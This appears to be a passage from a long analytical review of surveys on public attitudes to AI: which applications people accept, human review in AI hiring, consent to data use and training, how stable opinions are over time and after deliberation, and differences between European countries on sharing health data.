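Ordering groceries, planning staff schedules and organising parties also scored above 5.6. Launching conventional missiles (1.34), having a robot deliver a baby (1.75) and physically merging a pet with AI to make it cleverer (1.77) scored near the bottom. Only about 70 people rated each application, so small gaps in the ranking mean little.

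The wording of the list makes some of the low ratings hard to interpret. Many of the unpopular items specify that no human checks the AI, whereas the drug discovery item does not mention supervision. Participants who rejected AI sentencing may have objected to the AI, to the lack of a human judge or to both. The lack of a human does not always decide the rating, though. Customer service "without human involvement" scored 5.12, compared with 2.20 for air traffic control "without human oversight", presumably because mistakes in customer service are less serious.

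Participants gave their highest rating, 6.01, to thanking an AI assistant. They also found it acceptable for an organisation to shut down an AI system that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing (5.24). Eriksson and colleagues call this combination a paradox, but it is one only if participants believed the system's claim to be conscious. People can thank an AI out of habit while assuming it feels nothing.

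### Predicting what people will accept

The five qualities predict the average ratings remarkably well. For the 40 uses by organisations, Eriksson and colleagues fitted this formula, in which each quality stands for the share of participants who ticked it:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability

For hiring without human review, the result is:

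5.92 − 1.64(0.64) + 1.05(0.45) − 2.27(0.27) − 2.62(0.51) − 0.99(0.68) ≈ 2.72

The actual average was 2.73. A formula fitted to 40 uses should suit those 40, so the researchers also removed one of the 100 applications, fitted a formula to the other 99, and predicted the rating of the missing one. They repeated this for every application. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variance in average ratings. With only risk and benefit in the formula, the figure fell to 69.6%, so people don't seem to judge AI only by weighing its dangers against its usefulness.

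The 91.4% applies to average ratings, and individual ratings are much harder to predict. Only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings came from differences between applications, so even a perfect forecast of every application's average would leave most of it unexplained. The rest came from differences between people and random variation in their answers. A developer could use the formula to estimate how the public as a whole will rate a new product, but it would be a poor guide to what a particular customer thinks.

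The same participants also ticked the qualities and gave the ratings, one straight after the other, so someone who disliked an application may have ticked "risky" and "unnatural" to match their rating. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues measured each quality separately among people who accepted an application and people who rejected it, then averaged the two groups. The qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variance in the ratings. The two groups largely agreed on which applications were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all on which were beneficial (0.20).

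Participants with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting. The correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Experience of a specific application also correlated with accepting it, typically at 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people try what they find acceptable and then accept it more. A single survey can't separate these two effects, and it would find the same correlations if people merely avoided what they disliked.

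An earlier German study, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 1,100 members of an online panel about 71 short statements on what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 statements for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and whether the development would be positive or negative. Respondents were most positive about AI improving health (+24, where zero is neutral), acting as a conversation partner in elderly care (+18) and helping with their own tasks (+18). They were most negative about criminals misusing AI (−66), AI deciding about our death (−51) and AI supervising private life (−51).

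Perceived benefit counted for more than perceived risk in how positively people rated each statement. A one-point rise in a statement's usefulness score was associated with a 0.67-point rise in its overall value, and a one-point rise in its risk score was associated with a 0.49-point fall. Usefulness and risk together explained 96.5% of the variance in average value. How likely people thought the development was made no difference. The link between usefulness and value is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because asking whether something is useful is close to asking whether it is positive, and average answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.90.

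In the American data, benefit had the largest effect of the five qualities only for uses of AI in personal life. For uses by organisations, its effect was too small to distinguish from chance, and dishonesty, unnaturalness and risk all mattered more. That makes sense, because someone who uses AI to order groceries gets the benefit herself, while the benefit of automated hiring goes largely to the employer.

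The two studies also asked about different things. Many of the German statements describe outcomes, such as misuse by criminals, that nobody could choose to accept. Small changes in how a use is described matter too. Germans liked AI as a conversation partner for old people, but Americans rated relying on a robot to look after an elderly parent at only 2.82, a task that included washing as well as company. This difference seems more likely to come from the task than from nationality.

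### Why a prediction is not a justification

A formula can predict what people will reject without showing that they are right to reject it. Brauner and colleagues cite the sociologist Max Weber's position that science should stay neutral about values but may study the values people hold. The American study measures such values, but turning its results into a rule requires a further argument about which objections should count.

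Participants gave almost the same rating to a romantic relationship with a robot (1.89) as to criminal sentencing without human review (1.85). Of those who judged the relationship, 97% called it unnatural and 42% called it risky. For sentencing, 91% saw a risk and 62% saw a loss of accountability. A legislator has a strong reason to forbid automated sentencing, because it could send an innocent person to prison. That reason doesn't apply to an adult's private relationship, and disapproving of the relationship doesn't give others a claim to stop it. The formula doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of objection because it is designed only to predict the rating.

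Perceptions of risk can also be mistaken. If 94% of participants call a driverless car risky, that is evidence of their opinion, and engineers would have to measure the danger separately. "Dishonest" raises a different problem. Calling something dishonest already condemns it, so predicting disapproval from the share of people who tick "dishonest" partly means predicting one moral judgment from another.

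Public judgments can still be relevant to AI policy. People may have noticed a real problem, such as the difficulty of finding anyone to blame when an algorithm rejects them. The survey can reveal such an objection, but someone still has to examine whether it is sound.

### What Americans would allow AI tools to do

Eriksson and colleagues asked what is acceptable, which is different from what should be permitted. A person may find it unacceptable to write a dating profile with AI and still not want a law against it. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) comes closer to the question of rules. On 1–5 April 2026, the firm asked 1,082 US adult citizens from its volunteer panel what publicly available AI tools "should or should not be allowed" to do. Each person saw 10 of 15 items:

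| Activity | Should be allowed | Should not be allowed | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sexually explicit content of real adults without their consent | 4% | 88% | 8% |
| Identify private individuals in images without their consent | 7% | 77% | 14% |
| Recommend how people should vote | 8% | 73% | 17% |
| Give definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 59% | 20% |
| Give medical information short of a definitive diagnosis | 27% | 54% | 17% |
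| Give personalised legal advice | 27% | 45% | 26% |
| Advise on investments and finance | 39% | 34% | 25% |

Financial advice was the only one of the 15 that more people would allow than forbid, and the difference is within the margin of error.

Opposition to identifying strangers in photographs ranged from 68% of adults under 30 to 88% of those aged 65 and over, and included 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. But the question specified that the people had not consented, and every respondent saw that wording. Some may object to the identification itself, and others only to the lack of permission. Showing half the sample a version in which the person had agreed would measure how much consent affects opposition.

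On medical questions, people's own choices can differ from the rules they support. In the same survey, 30% had asked an AI tool for health advice and another 22% would consider it, yet 54% thought AI tools should not be allowed to give even general medical information. Unless sampling error has distorted both figures, some people must belong to both groups. They may trust themselves to spot bad advice but doubt that others will. The list also included child abuse images, bomb-making and hate speech, and people who had just said no to several such items may have been more likely to say no to the next one.

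### Consent to being subject to AI

Consent to being subject to AI is separate from consent to training. It concerns whether people who apply for a job, a loan or a hospital bed are allowed to refuse assessment by a model, to which they may have contributed nothing. Even if an AI company trained a hiring model entirely on licensed data, an employer could still use it on applicants who would rather deal with a person.

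Current laws protect that choice to different degrees, as Wang and colleagues explain in their study of AI hiring. The GDPR gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, along with rights to human intervention and to contest the result. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit and tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but doesn't require employers to provide one. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain recruitment systems, but that requirement alone doesn't give applicants a right they can invoke.

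The hiring experiment shows how much such protections matter to job seekers relative to one another. The AI systems that participants compared wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The table gives each feature's effect on the chance that people chose a system, and how far that effect changed between the lowest and highest error rates:

| Feature | Effect, in percentage points | Change as errors rise from 10% to 30% |
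|---|---|---|
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 | −4.6 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 | +0.1 |
| Human assessor from the start (opt-out) | 12.9 | +0.5 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 | +1.2 |

Participants valued having a human make the decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. They slightly preferred a human who decides after hearing the AI's suggestions to one who sees only the applicants the AI has let through. The audit had the smallest effect, perhaps because it protects groups and gives a rejected applicant no way to challenge the result.

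About 77% of participants chose systems with human involvement more often than systems in which the AI decided alone, so the large effect of human decisions is probably not due to strong feelings among a minority. This measure is rough because each participant made only eight choices.

### Is an appeal only for correcting mistakes?

People may like appeals because they correct mistakes. If that is the only reason, an appeal should matter more when the AI makes more mistakes. In the experiment, lowering the error rate by one percentage point made people about 1.4 points more likely to choose a system. If an appeal overturned half of all wrongful rejections, it would lower the effective error rate from 10% to 5%, or from 30% to 15%. Offering an appeal should then make people about 7 points more likely to choose the system in the first case and about 21 points more likely in the second.

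Participants valued an appeal about equally whatever the error rate. Its value changed by 0.1 points across the whole range, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to +2.2. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change under 5 points as negligible, and the changes for the appeal, the opt-out and the audit all counted as negligible by that standard. They favour the interpretation that people value a procedure partly for its own sake, because a chance to be heard expresses respect even when it doesn't alter the outcome. They cite earlier research in which people felt more fairly treated after having their say, even when it came too late to affect the decision.

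The result counts against the simplest version of the error-correction account, but it doesn't establish that respect is the reason. Participants were told that a review was available, but not how well it worked. They may have assumed that an employer with a bad AI system would also run a bad appeal process, which would cancel out the benefit of having more mistakes to correct. They may also have judged each feature separately, without considering how the error rate affects the value of an appeal. Even the lowest error rate was 10%, so there were always mistakes for an appeal to correct. Including an AI that never makes mistakes would be a sharper test, if participants found that believable.

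The reason people want a human involved matters for policy because human review often fails to improve decisions. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which human reviewers deferred to the AI's recommendation, or made the results less accurate when they intervened. This evidence should persuade people who want a human only to prevent errors to settle for a better model, but a more accurate model won't satisfy those who also want someone to listen to them.

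The protections in the experiment also had no drawbacks, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. Participants had to pick one of the two systems and couldn't refuse both. Real job seekers may feel similar pressure. On five-point scales, participants were more inclined to apply to employers that use AI in hiring (3.24) than to agree that those employers have a right to decide this way (2.85). Some participants (7.8%) doubted the employer's right but intended to apply anyway. An employer therefore can't treat many applications as proof that applicants accept its methods, just as a chatbot company can't treat an unchanged setting as consent.

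Patients seem to want a human involved as well. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate. 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% only a human and 3% only AI. Brian O'Neill, a computing professor at the university, attributes this to a lack of trust in AI. But 84% wanted AI to take part, and many respondents may have thought that two readers would catch more problems than one would. The answers support a right to a human doctor much more clearly than a right to a doctor who doesn't use AI.

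### People who limit their own use

People can avoid using a chatbot more easily than they can avoid an employer's screening software. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42% of British adults deliberately limit how much AI they use, but 70% think it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to it. The polling firm Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults on 12–15 June 2026 for the university and the research programme Responsible AI UK.

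The university says people limit their use of AI "largely" because of privacy and security, which overstates the result. Concern about data privacy, security and compliance was the most common reason, but only 29% gave it. Another 22% preferred to keep working the way they already do. A person who uses a chatbot every day but never for medical questions could count as limiting their use, so the 42% doesn't measure the share of Britons who reject AI.

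Kate Devlin, a co-author of the survey, concludes that people need meaningful ways to consent to the use of AI, including the ability to opt out "where it matters". That is a reasonable response to the 70% who feel unable to avoid AI, but the published answers don't show what those people would want to do about it. Some may see AI as unavoidable in the way that electricity is and not want to avoid it.

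The survey also complicates the American finding that experience and acceptance go together. The report on the results, *AI* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026), describes Generation Z, the youngest adults, as more likely than older people to use AI regularly and overwhelmingly confident in their ability to use it. Yet they also tend to think that AI has more risks than benefits, and they are more likely to limit their use. Frequent users may accept a particular tool because they know it well and still worry about how AI as a whole is affecting their job prospects.

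Another British survey found more positive attitudes. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults about chatbots in December 2025. It found that 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. On balance, participants expected chatbots to do more good than harm, whereas 52% of the King's sample thought AI had more risks than benefits and 34% thought the reverse. But the question about chatbots was narrower, and Enock and Margetts recruited participants through Prolific. Of these participants, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% nationally, according to a 2026 Ipsos study they cite.

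### Being told about AI in health care

Patients can hardly use a right to refuse an AI tool if they don't know that the hospital uses it, but there is little survey evidence on how much people want to be told. *Surveying Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Beets, Newman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 national surveys of Americans up to January 2022. The topics it lists include familiarity with AI, diagnosis, robotic care and data privacy, but not whether patients want to know when a doctor has used AI. The closest evidence above comes from hiring, where job seekers valued an explanation of the decision about as highly as the opt-out. Patients may feel differently, and an explanation involves more than a notice that AI was used.

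The older surveys suggest that many patients would not guess that AI was involved. In 2020, 48% of Americans had little or no awareness that AI could help diagnose disease, and only 19% knew a fair amount about it. Well before chatbots became popular, Americans were also more open to AI helping with medical care than making medical decisions. In 2021, 40% were excited about AI diagnosing medical problems and 35% were concerned, while in 2016 only 8% would have felt comfortable letting a computer with AI decide on their end-of-life care. Awareness has surely grown since then, but a patient who knows that hospitals use AI may still not know whether it read her own scan.

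## How stable are these views?

Some of the surveys above date from before most people had used a chatbot, and in nearly all of them each person answered each question only once. The answers could be different if the questions were reworded or the same people were asked again a week later. They might also change as public opinion shifts over the years, or once people have learned about the subject and discussed it.

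A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose 60 people in 100 have a firm view on whether AI developers should ask permission, with 45 in favour and 15 against, and the other 40 answer by tossing a coin. A poll will find about 65% in favour, and so will a second poll of the same people, although around 20 of them will have changed their answers. The overall figure is stable, but it understates support among people who have a firm view, which is 75%.

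### What AI models "learn" in an industry poll

Freshwater Strategy (2026), which ran the CCIA poll mentioned earlier, reports that British voters back "AI-friendly copyright reform". According to CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026), people who would let AI models "learn from publicly available online content" outnumber those who wouldn't by 14 percentage points. The split could be 57% to 43%, or 34% to 20% with 46% undecided.

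The level of support depends heavily on the word "learn". Matthew Sinclair, head of CCIA's London office, told a UK parliamentary committee that copyright was never meant to regulate learning. He argued that AI models learn from public information as people do, and that this should not require payment. A respondent who agrees that a model may "learn" from a blog has accepted this comparison with human learning without hearing anyone dispute it. The wording "copy blogs to build a commercial product" would describe the same activity and probably get less support. As CCIA summarises it, the question also omits copyright, permission and payment, so it is weak evidence for copyright reform.

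The poll's other questions focus on what Britain could lose through regulation. A majority would be concerned if the UK regulated AI more than other countries, potentially slowing innovation and driving companies and investment abroad. Among AI users, 69% worry about being at a disadvantage if the tools were no longer available. Freshwater Strategy attributes this worry to a majority of voters, but only 68% of voters use AI, so the worried users are about 47% of voters. CCIA adds its own argument that limiting access to British training data would worsen people's main worries, such as AI being unreliable. But someone who worries about privacy might well want tighter limits on training.

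Polls sponsored by the other side apparently leave out the opposite costs, such as dearer or worse AI tools. The main questions on training compare as follows:

| Poll | Key words, as reported | Cost or benefit mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, UK | "learn from" public content | none | supporters ahead by 14 points |
| Cambridge, UK | pay for content companies "have used" | payment to creators | 67% for, 9% against |
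| People vs Big Tech, six EU countries | train on personal data without asking first | loss of a prior say | 73–87% against |
| YouGov, US | use the open internet, including copyrighted data | none, but it mentions copyright | 20% for, 44% against |

When a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes asked the British public a different question, 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing their data with private companies to train AI, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). That question was about data from public services, while CCIA's was about data from the open web, so a person could consistently support one practice and worry about the other.

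CCIA's figures contain a less welcome result for its own side. Supporters led by 37 points among AI users and by 14 points overall. If x is the lead among the 32% who don't use AI, then:

0.68 × 37 + 0.32 × x = 14, so x ≈ −35

Among non-users, opponents led by about 35 points. CCIA expects the political case for its position to strengthen as more people use AI. But as with the American survey of a hundred uses of AI, people who dislike AI may be avoiding it, so wider use won't necessarily strengthen that case.

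### Testing the effect of wording

None of the gaps in the table measures a framing effect, because the polls also differ in country, date, sample and subject. A fair test would assign the wording at random. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) offers a suitable design for testing a word like "learn". Participants gave their views on AI, read a packet of the kind of material a layperson might find online, and then gave their views again. Comparing how far views move after people read human-like descriptions with how far they move after plainer ones separates the effect of the language from that of the subject.

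The British government ran a large randomised test on data sharing in 2024. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the UK's science and technology department, is the fourth round of the tracker survey that CDEI began in 2021. Respondents chose between pairs of data-sharing arrangements. The survey told half of them that the data was anonymised and the other half that it was identifiable. The change hardly affected what drove people's choices:

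| Share of total weight | Anonymised data | Identifiable data |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation sharing the data | 34% | 33% |
| Organisation receiving the data | 39% | 39% |
| Purpose | 12% | 12% |
| Safeguards | 15% | 15% |

The experiment can't support DSIT's conclusion that people's comfort depends less on whether data is anonymous than on who handles it. Both arrangements in a pair always had the same kind of data, and respondents had to pick one. Even if everyone had strongly objected to sharing identifiable data, they would still have chosen the arrangement they disliked less, and the weights could have been the same. The experiment does show that people rank organisations in much the same way whether the data is anonymous or identifiable. Schools were the main exception, since respondents were much more averse to schools sharing identifiable data, probably because it concerns children.

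Even a well-designed split test can't show how many people would answer the two wordings differently. If 60% of one group say yes to the first wording and 50% of the other group say yes to the second, that share could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. It would be 90% if 50% of people would agree only to the first version and 40% only to the second. To measure this share, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect in moral questions and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

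### Asking the same person twice

Test-retest reliability measures how closely people's answers match when they face the same question again. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 1 means that people's first answers perfectly predict their second answers, and 0 means that they don't predict them at all. Psychologists often treat 0.7 as adequate, though this is only a convention.

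In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. Many switched back and forth, seemingly at random. Converse argued that these people had no real opinion and picked an answer because the interviewer wanted one. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. The coin-tossers' answers in the example above are an extreme case.

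People are likely to have non-attitudes about AI training. In DSIT's survey, 37% of British adults knew nothing about how data is used to train AI, and another 34% knew only a little. Yet Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, says that the British public "has already made up its mind on AI". Both could be right, because someone can have a settled dislike of AI and still be guessing when a pollster asks about copyright exceptions.

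The most detailed evidence on whether people give the same answer when asked again comes from moral dilemmas. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

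When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, individuals made the same choice about 99% of the time. On the pairs that divided participants in the second and larger study, they made their usual choice only 86 to 88% of the time. This makes a single answer less dependable than it may sound. For someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time, the chance that any two answers conflict is:

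2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 24%

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. On the divisive pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they wavered more when their other answers implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first study's analysis and 52 in the second's, after Boerstler and colleagues dropped 30 of the 82 recruits for answering fewer than half the questions. Those who remained may have been unusually conscientious, in which case ordinary survey respondents would waver more.

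In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used a larger sample and a simpler task. They asked 288 people, mostly in Britain, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six stories, and repeated the questions six to eight days later. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On a seven-point scale, 49% of ratings changed, and 14% moved from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. More than half of participants reversed themselves on at least one story.

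Changing an answer is reasonable if the person has thought of a better argument, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of the same people a third time. If participants had good reasons for their changes, most should have lasted, but people who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again. Only about 17% of the changed ratings between the first two rounds came from participants who reported changing their minds after thinking about the stories or discussing them. Some of the other changes may be measurement error, since a person with a constant but mild opinion could choose 3 on the scale one week and 5 the next.

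Neither study was about data, and many people may find "should companies ask first?" much easier than choosing who gets a kidney. If the kidney results carry over, most people would repeat their answer to a question on which 87% of a country agrees, since it probably resembles the easy pairs. Answers to YouGov's American question, on which more than a third took neither side, would be more likely to change.

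The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) directly measures how stable opinions on AI are. The centre questioned 1,241 members of an American probability panel in February and March 2026, and again in June and July. The correlation between their answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for whether they would support new data centres in their area. It was 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month, a question about behaviour that should be easier to answer consistently unless people's habits really change. Americans therefore seem to hold their general view of AI about as steadily as they report their own use of it, and their answers don't look random. But the 0.64 covers only 1,089 people, apparently those who gave an opinion both times, so it leaves out many of the people most likely to have no opinion.

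### Changes over months and years

The two Annenberg surveys also show that one opinion can move quickly while related ones stay put:

| | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 42% | 39% |

Only the first change is too big to be due to chance. Among people who took part both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the change. Opposition rose at least as much among Republicans (from 39% to 54%) as among Democrats (from 57% to 69%). So an opinion poll about a practical dispute can be out of date within four months, even if opinion on AI in general has hardly changed.

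In Britain, Modhvadia reports, 72% of the public said in late 2024 that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the 2022/23 survey. Over the same period, concern rose about all six uses of AI that both surveys covered, while perceived benefits stayed about the same. The share concerned about AI assessing eligibility for welfare rose from 44% to 59%. Perceived benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six uses in the first survey but only three in the second.

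The two surveys sampled different people, and the report warns that the comparison indicates a trend without proving one. Only the second survey included Northern Ireland, but that can't account for much of the increase. Northern Ireland supplied 4% of the second sample, so even if everyone there had said yes and opinion elsewhere had not changed, the figure would have risen only from 62% to 63.5%. A ten-point rise in samples of this quality is probably a real change.

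It is harder to extend the series with later data. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports a later Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 89% supported independent regulation. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 72%, which measured how many people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws existed, because a person might support a regulator and remain just as uneasy about AI.

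The government's tracker suggests that Britons became slightly more positive about data while becoming more worried about AI. The share who think that collecting and analysing data is good for society rose from 40% in 2021 to 44% in 2024. The share who feel that people have control over who uses their data rose from 29% in 2022 to 35% in 2023, then stayed there. But the share who think that organisations are held accountable for misusing data fell from 45% to 40% in the last year of the series. Trust in the government to act in people's best interest rose by seven points that year, to 38%. This increase may have had little to do with data, since DSIT's fieldwork began less than two weeks after a general election brought in a new government.

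People's ranking of organisations changed much less than these percentages. Trust in the NHS fell from 89% to 85%, but it remained the most trusted organisation, followed by academic researchers at 76%. Social media companies were last at 33%. In DSIT's 2024 experiment, as in CDEI's in 2021, the NHS's involvement raised support for an arrangement the most, and big technology companies did badly. Between the two experiments, chatbots went from a novelty to something 60% of British adults had used in the past three months.

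The tracker's main sample is online, so a stable trend in it can miss people who think quite differently. In a separate telephone survey of people who rarely use digital technology, the NHS was again the most trusted organisation, trusted by 80%, but there was much less trust elsewhere. Only 42% trusted academic researchers and 6% trusted social media companies.

### After people have discussed it

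In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public about an issue, then survey them again after they have received balanced information, discussed the issue in small groups and questioned experts. The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, developed the method. It is meant to find out what the public would think if people had the time and information to consider an issue properly, which makes it well suited to addressing non-attitudes.

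To tell how much a discussion changed people's views, organisers also need a control group that answers both surveys without taking part. If support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 58% in the control group, the discussion accounts for about four of the participants' 12 points. If organisers had held a forum on data centres between the two Annenberg surveys without a control group, they might have credited the discussion with a 12-point shift that was happening anyway.

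Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll that had control groups. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from Colorado's law on AI that makes or informs decisions about consumers. Assuming random selection, the margin of error would be about 7 points for the national group and 14 for the Colorado group, so the Colorado group could reveal only large differences from the rest of the country. The law concerns model use, and participants discussed decision-making algorithms, not generative AI, so the results can't show whether discussion changes people's views on training data.

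In another Stanford forum, on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. According to Stanford FSI, they were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Participants may have held this condition from the start rather than changed their minds. Someone who would accept a banking agent only if it asks before moving money would have to answer no to a plain question about banking agents, but could state that condition in a discussion.

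The forum closest to the subject of consent met in Vancouver on 20–22 February 2026, as one of four regional meetings of a Canadian youth assembly of 100 people aged 17 to 23. *Gen(Z)AI* (Lam, Hayes and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants considered the way AI systems collect and disclose data "deliberately opaque", which makes informed consent difficult. They wanted ways to report harm and obtain a remedy, as well as limits on manipulative design. The report gives no before-and-after figures and had no control group, so it can't show whether three days of discussion changed anyone's view. Participants may already have held similar views, since a 2025 study by Canada's privacy commissioner found nine in ten Canadians concerned about the use of their personal information to train AI. The discussion went further than a poll finding that people want to be asked, because participants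 explained why being asked often isn't enough.

Average scores before and after a discussion can also hide most of the changes in opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that people take up well-reasoned arguments selectively, and that deliberation rearranges opinions in ways that standard measures of polarisation may not detect. If 20 people in 100 switch to the view that developers must ask permission and another 20 switch away from it, the total in favour stays the same even though 40 people have changed their minds.

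### Which results to rely on

The preference for hospitals and universities over technology companies is the best-supported finding so far. It appears in experiments with different designs, hardly depends on whether the data is anonymous, and persisted in Britain after chatbots arrived. Support for more regulation has risen in Britain and held steady over four months in the United States, but how many people favour it depends on the answer choices offered, as Talbot Mills Research's Australian results showed.

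Opposition to training without permission is less certain. It leads in every poll above that mentions permission or copyright, and its lead in Europe is large enough that ordinary wavering is unlikely to reverse it. But CCIA's result suggests that the other side could lead if a poll described training as learning from public content. The evidence that the public wants creators to be paid is weaker still, because the main British figure comes from a single question asked by a sponsor with a stake in the answer. It is also unclear how discussion would affect these views, because the poll with control groups was about automated decisions and the forum on consent had no control groups.

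Pollsters could test both the effect of wording and the consistency of people's answers by surveying the same people twice, a few months apart. In the first survey, half the sample would read that AI models "learn from" public web pages, and the other half that companies "copy" them to build AI products. In the second, some people in each half would see the same wording again and the rest would see the other version. Those who saw the same wording twice would show how often people change their answers anyway, and any extra switching among the rest would be the effect of the wording.

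## How much do views differ between countries?

In a survey of adults in 32 countries, Ipsos (2026) found that 74% in India and 26% in France agreed that they trust companies using AI to protect their personal data. International surveys on AI often find gaps this large. These gaps are hard to interpret because countries also differ in who answers online surveys and in how readily people agree with a statement. They are even less useful for predicting an individual's answer, since country accounts for only about 6% of the variation in answers to this question.

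### The same scenarios in 12 countries

The fairest way to compare countries is to show people in all of them the same detailed scenarios. Biasiotto, Viberg Johansson and colleagues (2023), in *Public Preferences for Digital Health Data Sharing*, did this with 5,015 people in 12 European countries between August 2020 and August 2021. Each person read 16 descriptions of a scheme for sharing their health data and accepted or rejected each one. Five features varied:

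| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Who collected the data | health care provider, academic project, technology company |
| Who would use it | national authority, academic project, drug company, technology company |
| Why | checking quality, developing a product, studying a policy, marketing |
| Information and consent | asked for consent, told and able to opt out, only told, not told |
| Review by a committee | of transfer and use, of transfer only, none |

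Across the whole sample, information and consent mattered most, followed by review, purpose, user and collector. As in the earlier health experiments, this order depends on the options respondents were given. One option was not telling people at all, which respondents strongly disliked.

Biasiotto and colleagues then used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups by their pattern of answers. Researchers choose the number of groups, and a program finds the groups that make the actual answers most likely. The team tried up to six groups and settled on four. All four groups rated marketing the worst purpose and a technology company the worst collector, but they differed greatly in how willing they were to share data.

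The published scores make it possible to predict how each group would respond to a scheme that resembles AI training. In this scheme, a technology company that makes apps for predicting diagnoses gets data from people's health care providers to develop a new product, and a committee reviews the transfer and use. For the group that cared most about consent, the score when the company asks first is:

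0.20 (provider) + 0.00 (technology company) − 0.11 (new product) + 0.30 (review) + 2.04 (consent) − 0.86 (general reluctance) = 1.57

The predicted share who accept is 1 / (1 + e^−1.57) ≈ 83%. If the company doesn't tell people, −3.10 replaces 2.04 and the share drops to 3%. The same calculation for every group gives:

| Group | Share of sample | Asked first | Told, can opt out | Only told | Not told |
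|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly refuse | 22% | 9% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| Care most about consent | 24% | 83% | 74% | 29% | 3% |
| Mostly accept | 16% | 98% | 97% | 94% | 80% |
| Weigh all the details | 39% | 65% | 65% | 58% | 39% |
| Everyone | | 62% | 60% | 45% | 29% |

Overall, respondents supported opt-in and opt-out almost equally. They cared much more about knowing about the scheme and being able to refuse than about which rule applied. Only the second group clearly preferred opt-in.

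Biasiotto and colleagues conclude that 84% of respondents preferred not to share their health data. That figure includes everyone outside the "mostly accept" group, even the 39% who weighed the details. These respondents, the largest group, would accept a scheme with average features about 46% of the time, so they are more accurately described as undecided.

### Northern, Central and Southern Europe

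All four groups were present in every region, in different proportions. The first four rows below follow from the published model, and the last applies them to the scheme above:

| | Northern | Central | Southern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly refuse | 25% | 15% | 27% |
| Care most about consent | 22% | 23% | 31% |
| Mostly accept | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Weigh all the details | 37% | 41% | 35% |
| Would accept the scheme if asked first | 60% | 68% | 58% |

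"Northern" here means the Nordic countries except Finland, plus Britain and Ireland. "Central" means Germany, France, Austria and the Netherlands, and "Southern" means Italy and Spain. The largest gap between regions is 10 points. In every region, support for the scheme would fall by more than 30 points if the company stopped telling people about it.

Biasiotto and colleagues also analysed each region separately and found sharper contrasts over consent. In Northern Europe, 57% preferred an opt-out to being asked, whereas Central Europeans were all counted as preferring to be asked. In Southern Europe, 40% preferred being asked, 35% an opt-out and 25% only being told. But the analysis assigns each group's average preference to all its members, even when the average leans only slightly one way, so it can't show that every Austrian and Dutch respondent wanted to be asked.

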